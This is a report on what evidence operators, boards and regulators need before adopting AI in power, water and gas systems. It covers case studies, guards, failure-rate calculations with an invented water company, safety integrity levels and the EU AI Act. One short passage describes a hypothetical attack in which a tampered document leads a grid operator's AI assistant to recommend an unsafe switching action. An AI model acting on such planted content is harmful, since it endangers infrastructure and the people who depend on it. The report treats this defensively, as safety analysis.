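# Deciding whether to adopt AI in critical systems: the assurance information decision-makers need

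## AI in critical systems, and who needs assurance about it

Critical systems are those whose failure can injure people or cut off something a population depends on, such as electricity, clean water, transport or hospital care. Under US law, infrastructure is critical if its loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives that definition and lists the sixteen sectors that federal policy recognises, from dams to financial services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, adds that these systems depend on one another, contain a lot of old equipment, tolerate little failure and can rarely be stopped for a test.

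Most of the physical work in critical systems is controlled by operational technology, the computers, sensors and controllers that open valves, switch circuits and start pumps. This work has been automated for decades, but some of the software now learns its behaviour from data. Each operator (the organisation that runs the service) must decide whether to rely on that software, and regulators must then judge the decision.

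### What AI does in these systems now

Forecasting is a fairly low-risk way to start using AI in a critical system. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. Its *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes Quartz Solar, a tool now used in its control room. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and NESO uses the prediction to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. NESO estimates that this saves about £30 million a year. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed the tool, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting* (2025) that it is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's earlier tools and has halved large errors. The reduction in large errors matters more for safety, because the reserve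 exists to cover them.

Water companies use AI for maintenance. Yorkshire Water monitors around 2,500 assets, including submerged sewage pumps, with a system that reads the current and voltage of each motor and sorts deviations into types of fault. The company plans to monitor more than 4,000 in total, according to Water Industry Journal's *Yorkshire Water scales AI-driven asset monitoring*. Southern Water ran a year-long trial of the same product, and according to H2O Global News it found 63 developing faults and avoided an estimated £5 million in damage and penalties. That result is useful, but nobody can work out from the number of faults found how many the system missed.

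GridOptions is an AI tool that advises operators in the control room of TenneT, a Dutch grid company. It looks for lines that will overload within the next 24 hours and offers several ways to prevent this, with the evidence for and against each. A person chooses and carries out the action. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested it with all eight senior control-room operators who use it. Everyone completed the tasks, some with help, and trust scored a moderate 69 out of 100. The workload and usability scores were excellent but came from three people. The trial is decent evidence that people can use the tool, but it doesn't show whether they would notice poor advice, because, as the researchers point out, it never gave them any.

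Some AI systems act by themselves. Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has to buy extra power at short notice when supply and demand don't match. Its AI tool was first meant to help the staff who bought that power, but they hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot that decides how much power is needed, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff regularly check the results. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) uses AI agents that learn by trial and error to directly control the unit that strips acid gas out of natural gas. Yokogawa first trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, and connected them through the existing control system so that the plant kept its safety functions. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less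 steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas. Neither company's account includes a figure for how often the system chooses wrongly.

### How far adoption has gone

In a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation RAND Europe found limited information about where infrastructure operators deploy AI, how dependent they are becoming on it, and whether they have safeguards for when it fails (*AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, 2026). The available evidence is scattered across sectors. RAND Europe is building indicators to fix this, starting with energy and water.

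In October 2023 the US President ordered the federal agencies responsible for each sector to assess its AI risks within 90 days, and GAO reviewed the 17 resulting assessments. All of them listed uses of AI, with more than 150 beneficial ones in total, though agencies could include potential uses as well as actual ones. Only one assessment estimated how likely any harm was, and GAO found none that measured both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Most agencies attributed this to a lack of data, among other reasons. They also reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, which is consistent with the cases above.

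The gap is still open. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security fix its guidance for these assessments, but in July 2026 it listed that recommendation as unfinished, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. New sector assessments must wait for a wider policy review. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and this figure is sometimes used in place of the missing information. It covers the government's own use, so it is a poor guide to AI use by power and water companies.

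Official counts would probably be too low in any case. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", where staff use unapproved tools for jobs like troubleshooting or writing code and leave no record of it. An operator may therefore not know how much it relies on AI. Someone deciding whether to adopt AI has no sector-wide failure record to consult, and will have to get most of the evidence from the operator's own site and from the supplier, the organisation that builds or sells the system.

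### What assurance is, and who asks for it

Assurance, a term from accountancy, is defined in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. For a critical system, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether people can rely on the system for a stated use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety arguments for critical systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they say that a claim of assurance needs good reasons to believe that harmful failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. A demand is an occasion when the system has to respond correctly. Making a system more reliable is welcome, but on this view it does not amount to assurance until someone can justify the bound.

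Testing is one source of evidence for such a claim, but it is not enough on its own when the claim is about rare failures. An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing a single copy would take around 115,000 years. Aviation can support the claim because engineers also examine how the system works. Most uses of AI in a water company don't need a failure rate nearly that low, so testing can provide much more of the evidence.

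Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product or process meets a standard. Legal compliance means that the operator and supplier have met their duties under the law. Either can contribute to assurance, but a system can have both and still be wrong for a particular site, because hazards arise from the surroundings as much as from the product. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software separately, because software is only safe or unsafe as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Standards for AI in infrastructure are still forming. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has circulated a concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI risk framework.

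The people who use assurance need it for different decisions. For example, a hypothetical water company is considering a model to detect faults in its pumps. Its board has to decide whether the company should accept the risk at all, and needs to know what it will have to answer for if a missed fault puts sewage into a river. The engineering manager needs to know whether the model beats the present method on these pumps, and what catches the faults it misses. The control-room operator needs to know whether to believe an alarm. Missed faults are harder for the operator to deal with, because without an alarm nothing prompts anyone to doubt the model. The regulator wants to see whether the company can justify its decision and has met its obligations. An insurer will ask how large a loss could get, and in particular whether a single flaw in the model could disable pumps at many sites on the same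 day.

A supplier's average accuracy figure gives the engineering manager a starting point but is little use to the other four. Much of the skill in assurance is in drawing several different answers from one body of evidence, and a growing number of firms sell help with this.

### Why learned models are harder to assure

With conventional software, engineers first write down what the system must achieve in the world and which hazards it must avoid. They then write a specification of how it will work, build it, and check the program against the specification with code reviews, analysis and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in this last check. Accidents come from the earlier steps. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the chance that a single faulty sensor would give the flight-control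 software false readings.

Machine learning systems can't be checked against a full specification, as earlier systems could, because the developer supplies examples instead of rules. In the invented pump case, the examples would be electrical recordings, each labelled to show whether the pump was healthy or failing. Nobody writes out which patterns of current indicate a failing bearing, and developers who could do so might not need the model.

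Engineers also cannot make up for this by reading the model as they would read a program. Training produces a large set of numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to understand them in the way assurance requires.

The model also depends on its data in a way that ordinary code does not. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, warn that good sensor data is hard to collect, especially from equipment spread over many sites. If the training data includes few recordings from an older make of pump, the model may do badly on that make while its overall score looks fine.

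The same agencies describe drift, where a model loses accuracy after deployment because it receives inputs that its training data did not represent, or because the operator has changed the process. The supplier may also change the model. Engineers can usually trace which functions an update to conventional software affects, but retraining can change a model's answers on cases that nobody meant to alter, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

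Opinions differ on how much all this matters. Some people try to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and adjustment. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check or block its outputs and that engineers can assure separately. They concede that guards are hard to build when the guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car that has to recognise other vehicles. Guards are easier to build for much infrastructure. A few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow are enough to tell whether a reactor core is within safe limits, and a pump can have a simple temperature cut-out that works regardless of the model's output. Relying on guards seems the stronger position for most plant, at least until someone can justify tight bounds for the models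 themselves.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

The difficulty varies with the kind of AI. A purpose-built predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category, such as tomorrow's solar output or a type of pump fault. Because it does one task, people can usually agree on what counts as an error and count them. CISA and ASD's ACSC say most such models are used close to the physical process, in controllers, supervisory systems and maintenance planning.

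A general-purpose language model takes in text, and often images, and writes a response. Its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and the model can fabricate a plausible answer. The agencies find these models mostly in business networks, away from the plant, and advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The maker of a general-purpose model does not know whether it will summarise maintenance logs or suggest valve settings. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, whoever builds the application must therefore define the surroundings, the requirements and the hazards. An operator that adapts such a model for its own use takes on all of this work, perhaps without noticing.

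An agent carries out actions. It may use a language model or, like the controllers at Fadhili, a quite different technology, so an operator can infer little about the technology from the label alone. The operator needs to establish which actions the agent can take, how quickly, and who or what can stop it. A system's authority can also change while its job stays much the same. Swissgrid's tool chose which power to buy both before and after its conversion, but before the conversion a person could stop a bad choice from affecting the grid.

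That person is a weaker safeguard than they seem. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with a document that a grid company's AI assistant consults. The assistant officially only gives advice, but when it recommends an unsafe switching action, a tired control-room operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

### How assurance can fail a decision-maker

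Bloomfield and Rushby name three main ways AI assurance can go wrong. The first is addressing the wrong risks, often because the assessor examines only the algorithm instead of the whole service, including its people. A thorough test of the pump model, for example, would not reveal that the maintenance crew had lost the habit of listening to the pumps after two years without trouble. Bought-in evidence can also address the wrong risks. Much safety work on the most capable general-purpose models concerns malicious users and catastrophic misuse, and does not show an operator how often the model will make up a part number.

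Assurance can also address the right risk with methods that are too weak. The usual methods for AI are random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its flaws), and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these provide very low confidence. Doing more of them does not help much. A critical system needs to be orders of magnitude more reliable than an everyday one, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that achieving this takes different engineering, such as guards, and a different kind of justification.

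Finally, good evidence can reach people in a form they cannot use. A full assurance case, the structured argument that a system is good enough for its stated use, is often too long for the people who deploy the system to read. They need to know why they should trust the system and under what conditions they should not. If control room staff are told only its average accuracy, they will have no reason to trust it less during a storm unlike anything in its training data.

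## Stating the decision and setting the required performance

Nobody can judge whether an AI system is good enough until someone has written down what it is for and how often it may fail. A page or two will do. The operator should write this before seeing any test results, because afterwards it is tempting to settle for whatever performance the supplier offers.

The calculations from here on use the invented water company, whose figures are also invented. It runs 40 pumping stations, and its pumps develop about 200 faults a year. Maintenance crews currently inspect for these faults and miss 10% of them. Each miss costs £50,000 in repairs and short interruptions. The company is considering an AI system that would check every station once an hour and warn the crews of developing faults. The system would cost £400,000 a year, including the time crews would lose to false alarms.

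### Writing down the decision

The statement starts with the function, which is the effect the system must have on the service. "Warn the crew early enough to repair the pump before it stops" describes a function, and people can check afterwards whether it happened, whereas "Find anomalies in the motor current" describes a method. The function also determines what counts as a demand. For the pumps, a demand is a developing fault, so there are 200 demands a year, and the miss rate is the probability of failure on demand.

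Hourly checks at forty stations add up to about 350,000 a year, nearly all of them on healthy pumps. If one check in 1,000 raised a false alarm, the crews would get about 350 false alarms a year, more than the number of real faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to find out how many false alarms to expect relative to the number of real events.

Next, the operator defines the boundary of the system, which should include people as well as equipment. For the pumps, it includes the sensors, the data link, the model, the people who read the alarms, the repair crew, and the supplier's update process. If an alarm arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, after the pump has stopped, the alarm would count as a success in a test of the model, even though the service missed the fault.

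The statement should then name the baseline and the other options. The agencies tell operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing a more complex one. The water company might cut its miss rate by inspecting more often, fitting vibration sensors with fixed alarm limits, or replacing the oldest pumps. If it compares the AI system only with present practice, it may pay £400,000 a year for an improvement that a cheaper method would have given. It also has to measure the baseline. The company learns of a missed fault only when a pump breaks down, so somebody has to work out the 10% from the breakdown records.

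Engineers often look for hazards by asking what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For example, a missing alarm leaves the crew unaware of a fault, while a false one may send the only crew on duty to the wrong station. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extra prompts for AI, such as asking what would happen if the output were a lie. Precautions can also create hazards, so a cut-out that stops a pump to protect it could cause a sewage overflow if it trips during a storm.

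### What the AI system may do by itself

The statement also has to set out the AI system's authority, meaning what it can do without anyone's agreement. CISA and ASD's ACSC sort established and potential uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from the machinery up to head office.

| Level | What operates there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplying the data from which models learn |
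| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process or line | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data alongside office data |

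The level alone does not determine how much authority a system has. The hypothetical pump model would be at Level 3 and only give advice. If the company later let it stop pumps, it would still be at Level 3 but could do much more damage. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

The agencies also favour a network design that enforces such a limit. The plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. Without a connection to the pumps, the AI system cannot stop them if it fails. Thapa and colleagues call the general approach bounded deployment. The operator restricts what the AI system can do, what it connects to and how far a failure can spread, requires human approval at certain points, and keeps a way to undo the system's actions. Nuclear regulators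 also consider an AI system's freedom to act when they grade proposed uses.

The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions concerns physical harm to people or property, so an engineer could still use one to draft a maintenance report. But a model may also make things up when it only gives advice, and an invented pressure reading is dangerous whether a person or a machine acts on it. Language models have improved a good deal since the agencies wrote this in December 2025, but assurance requires a justified bound on failures, which improvement alone does not provide.

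### How critical the decision is

The last item in the statement is how soon anyone would notice that the decision was wrong, and whether they could reverse it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish critical systems, whose failure does serious harm, from critical decisions, where a wrong choice could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed, or nobody could put it right afterwards. They argue that the evidence has to be good enough for the decision as well as for the system.

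A company needs much better evidence to replace its pump inspectors with a fault-detection model than to try the same model alongside them. A missed fault that nobody else catches would do the same harm in either case. But in a six-month trial at two stations, with crews carrying on their inspections, the crews would find most of the faults the model missed, and the company could drop the model the next day. If the company instead installed the model at all 40 stations and disbanded the inspection team, it would discover missed faults only when pumps broke down, and the people who knew how to inspect the pumps would have left.

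A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. A company that could easily go back to inspections after a month of using AI may be unable to after three years.

Mistakes take especially long to notice when failures are rare. If serious outages averaged 0.4 a year and occurred independently, the company would still have about a two in three chance of having none in its first year. A year without a serious outage would therefore be poor evidence that it had made the right choice.

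The operator should decide in advance when it would go back to its non-AI method. The agencies recommend setting performance and safety thresholds for this. They also want operators to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system without disrupting critical work. Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI deployments partly by how long it takes to contain a failure after detecting it. For the pump company, that would be the time it takes to get inspectors back to all 40 stations.

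### A worked assessment of generator maintenance

CISA and ASD's ACSC give operators a fictional example of an assessment. An organisation wants to use AI to predict failures of an industrial generator because downtime and maintenance cost it too much. It aims to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. It lists the stakeholders and the historical data the system will need. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for operators to act on them. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively the equipment runs, improves by 10%.

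These targets are specific enough to check, and a board could read the whole assessment in a few minutes. However, the assessment is weak on failure. The only risk it lists is that the organisation might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that a generator breaks down without warning, which would usually be worse. The organisation asks for "reliable" detection but sets no miss rate. Nobody can observe the three measures of success until the system has been in use for some time, so they cannot help anyone decide whether to switch it on. An operator could usefully copy the format, but would have to add a limit on how often the system may fail.

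### From tolerable risk to a failure rate

A required failure rate starts from how much harm people will tolerate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three categories in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that people regard them as trivial in their daily lives. Tolerable risks fall between the two. People live with them for the sake of the benefits, on the understanding that whoever creates the risk keeps it under control and continues to look for ways to reduce it.

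HSE gives rough figures for these boundaries, expressed as one person's chance of being killed in a year. A risk becomes unacceptable at about 1 in 1,000 for workers and about 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom the risk is imposed. It becomes broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million for either group. These figures cover a person's total risk from an activity, so a single hazard can account for only part of each limit.

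British law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, even when the risk is already below the upper boundary. They must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For example, a company should fit a cheap extra sensor that would halve a risk to its workers, even if that risk is already tolerable. The same test can favour AI, because an operator that turns down an inexpensive AI system may have to explain why if there is good evidence that the system would prevent injuries.

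Bloomfield and Rushby describe what people will tolerate as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, so decision-makers cannot answer it from the numbers. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, but Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen whom they quote, thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. The public may therefore reject an AI system even if it beats the baseline. It is uncertain how far this applies to infrastructure, since few people know or care what detects faults in a sewage pump until a failure floods a street.

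For the invented water company, routine misses are mainly a question of money. The crews now miss 20 faults a year, which costs £1 million. If the AI system takes over from them and its £400,000 is all extra spending, the company breaks even when misses cost £600,000. That is 12 faults out of 200, so on cost alone the system must miss fewer than 6% of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby associate even weak assurance with failure rates of around one in 1,000, so 6% is an undemanding target by the standards of safety engineering. At a miss rate of 2%, the system would miss four faults a year and leave the company £400,000 better off, before any fuller weighing of costs and benefits.

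Serious outages, in which a station is out of action for days and sewage reaches a river, need a separate limit. The company's board will tolerate one every four years, or 0.25 a year. If the board only added the cost of these outages to its other costs, savings on routine repairs could appear to outweigh a disaster that neither customers nor the regulator would forgive. This limit does not come from HSE's figures, which concern deaths. If an outage could kill someone, the company would also have to meet those figures, which are far stricter.

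### What a guard contributes

In the invented example, every pump has a temperature cut-out that stops it before it wrecks itself, so that a standby pump can take over. This is the guard. A missed fault leads to a serious outage only if the guard fails as well, which gives a simple formula:

serious outages a year = faults a year × miss rate × share of missed faults on which the guard fails

| Method | Faults missed a year | Guard fails on | Serious outages a year | Within the limit of 0.25? |
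|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present inspections | 20 | 1% of them | 0.2 | Yes |
| AI system, with no tendency to fail together | 4 | 1% of them | 0.04 | Yes |
| AI system, with a tendency to fail together | 4 | 10% of them | 0.4 | No |

If the guard fails on 1% of the AI system's misses, adopting the system cuts serious outages from one in five years to one in 25. If the guard fails on 10% of them, serious outages double to one every two and a half years, even though the AI system misses only a fifth as many faults as the crews do. The company is worse off than it is now if the guard's failure rate is above 5%, and it breaks its own limit at 6.25%.

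The guard's failure rate can differ between the rows because it applies only to faults that the first check missed. Water in a control cabinet could disable both the current sensor that feeds the model and the temperature sensor that triggers the cut-out. A slowly cracking shaft may not change either reading much until it breaks. Crews who look at the pumps and listen to them miss different faults from the cut-out, so the example keeps the 1% figure for their row.

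Two systems with different designs can fail in the same situations, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Testing cannot feasibly rule this out. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it simplistic to assume that failures are independent and multiply their probabilities, which would imply that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together only once in 100 million. They think engineers can still gain modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is missing.

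For the pumps, engineers could check past breakdowns to see whether the cut-out worked on the faults the model would have missed. With only about four misses a year, this evidence would build up slowly. They would also need to trace every sensor, cable, power supply and piece of software that the model and the cut-out share, and separate as many as they can.

A fatal accident in 2018 shows how a system can lose a safeguard. An experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never determined where she was heading. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that Uber had disabled the braking system fitted by the manufacturer, Volvo, in favour of its own, which braked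 only a fraction of a second before the collision. Nobody can be sure that Volvo's system would have saved her, but disabling it removed a check that did not depend on Uber's software.

Bloomfield and Rushby put most trust in guards that use neither AI nor the AI system's picture of its surroundings, because a guard that relies on that picture will share its mistakes. They point to nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if that fails. Engineers give the shutdown system the strongest assurance, but the second system is still valuable because it makes emergency shutdowns rarer.

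The pump model would similarly reduce the faults that reach the cut-out from 20 a year to four. If the company placed no trust in the model, the cut-out would have to handle all 200 faults a year and fail on no more than one in 800. A cut-out that failed on 1% of them would allow two serious outages a year. The company is therefore relying on the AI system to keep serious outages within its limit, and has to justify the miss rate it claims for the system.

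### How confident the operator needs to be

A required failure rate doesn't specify how confident the operator must be that the system achieves it. Being 95% confident means expecting to be wrong one time in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case should provide judgments of both how safe the system is and how much confidence that assessment deserves. High confidence in a failure rate doesn't mean the rate is low, and a system that seems never to fail may have had hardly any testing.

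The required failure rate and the required confidence are separate choices. The failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many failures the operator can tolerate. The confidence depends on what happens if the assessment is wrong, so more critical decisions require more of it. The water company could start a two-station trial on fairly weak evidence that the model misses fewer than 6% of faults, but it might insist on 95% confidence in the same figure before ending inspections everywhere.

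The effect of the remaining doubt depends on how badly the model could perform. Suppose the company is 95% confident that the model misses no more than 2% of faults, and that if this is wrong, the model misses 10%, as the crews do. The company should then expect an average miss rate of up to 2.4%, which is still comfortable. But if being wrong meant that the model missed every fault, the average could be as high as 6.9%, and the company would lose money. A short trial could rule out anything so extreme fairly cheaply, because somebody would notice if the model never raised a correct alarm.

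Doubt about whether a system meets its target matters far more when the target is strict. For example, a shutdown system might be required to fail on no more than one demand in a million. Its assessors are 95% confident that it meets this target, but if they are wrong, it fails once in 1,000 demands. The average failure rate is then about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the target. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the assessors are wrong, so improving the system further would barely lower the average until someone had reduced the doubt.

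The confidence required rises with the criticality of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the light form of assurance that suits a home fridge with the rigorous case that a safety-critical system needs. Most operators will need something in between, and the sources offer no formula for choosing a percentage. It makes sense to choose the percentage and record the reason for it when writing the statement, so that nobody can quietly lower it when the test results come in.

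### Safety integrity levels and standards for AI

Engineers already have a common scale for the reliability of safety equipment. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly), defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level sets one reliability range for functions demanded no more than once a year and another for functions demanded more often or working continuously.

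| Level | Chance of failing on a demand (at most one demand a year) | Chance of a dangerous failure in an hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

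With the AI system in place, each of the 40 stations would have a missed fault about once in ten years, so the cut-outs belong in the column for rare demands. To keep the company within its limit, they can fail on at most 6.25% of those faults, a rate that falls within SIL 1. Each station develops about five faults a year, so the hourly column would apply to the AI system. Its 2% miss rate therefore does not show that it reaches SIL 1.

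To claim a SIL, engineers must meet the numerical target and also use the design and checking methods that IEC 61508 prescribes for that level. Ladkin points out a more basic problem, which is that these methods do not work for software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and engineers usually regard a trained model that way. Statistical testing might fill the gap in theory, but Ladkin describes its use for safety software as controversial. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the consultancy Gofore (2025) reports that a revision is under way.

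Standards bodies have started to deal with AI separately. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. An operator should still take it seriously because, as Ladkin notes, courts treat such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, whether or not they are binding.

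Ladkin also doubts that TR 5469 fits every kind of AI. TR 5469 describes an AI component as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults to produce something like a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with the flight controls that NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter, in which a neural network helped to steer the aircraft and so affected the conditions it would sense next. The description does not fit these controls, so Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's advice does not automatically apply to them. The pump model fits the description well because it takes in readings and returns a warning. The AI controllers at the Fadhili gas plant act directly on the process, so their operator would need to check the fit more carefully.

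A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being drafted. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing functional-safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for engineers, was still based on a draft at the end of June and warned that the content might change. An operator citing TS 22440 in a contract should therefore check its status and name the exact version.

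The water company does not have to wait for the new standards, because its cut-outs contain no AI and engineers can assess them under IEC 61508 as it stands. The new standards would matter much more if the company wanted to remove the cut-outs and let the model protect the pumps by itself.

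## What regulators and public authorities ask to see

The hypothetical water company now has a statement of what its pump model is for and how often it may fail, but regulators may ask for more. Regulatory regimes differ in what evidence they require, who must produce it, who checks it, and whether the system must meet a numerical target. Most cover a single sector, though the EU's AI Act covers AI in general. Nuclear regulation is especially useful to study because British regulators have worked through real AI proposals with the companies that made them.

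### Which infrastructure the EU AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Its second point, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

According to the Act's preamble, a safety component of this kind directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but the service could run without it. The preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components meant only for cyber security. An AI tool that schedules pumps to save electricity would probably fall outside the category. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) also notes that not all AI in these sectors is high-risk.

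The pump model would be a borderline case if the company were in the EU. Its warnings help to prevent floods, but the cut-out, not the model, directly protects each pump. Annex III also mentions the supply of water but not sewage. Earlier advice may be out of date, because the European Union's amending *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) calls the notion of a safety component crucial for classification and says that it should be targeted. A supplier can argue that its system for a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but it must document its reasons. An operator should ask for the supplier's classification in writing, because both parties' duties depend on it.

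AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts can also become high-risk through the EU safety laws for those products. Machinery is now an exception. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission will add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. A supplier that sold the fault detector as a safety component of the pump itself might have to meet those requirements.

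### What the Act requires of suppliers and operators

Most of the evidence comes from the supplier. Article 9 of the Act requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the supplier chooses beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and consistent performance in those respects, but gives no figure for any of them.

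The supplier must also compile a technical file under Article 11 that describes the design, data and tests, and includes signed test reports. Authorities can demand this file, but the Act gives the operator no general right to see it. The operator receives the instructions for use required by Article 13, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy.

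A model can have high accuracy and still miss every fault. The pump model would make about 350,000 hourly checks a year. If each of the 200 faults lasted for ten checks, a model that never raised an alarm would be right in more than 99% of checks. The water company should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because a supplier could declare the accuracy without disclosing either.

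Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the operator to use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and ensure that any input data under the operator's control is relevant and representative. The operator must also keep the logs for at least six months, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has both the supplier's and the operator's duties.

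Suppliers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own quality management and technical file against the Act and sign a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws already require it. National authorities can investigate later, and the supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. An operator shown a declaration should therefore ask who, if anyone, has independently checked the tests.

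### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament adopted the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

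One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A supplier that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act, so the standards would make words like "appropriate" more concrete. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that supply AI systems. The others were still in development.

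The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, so suppliers may have to justify their own measures of accuracy in December 2027 with little official guidance.

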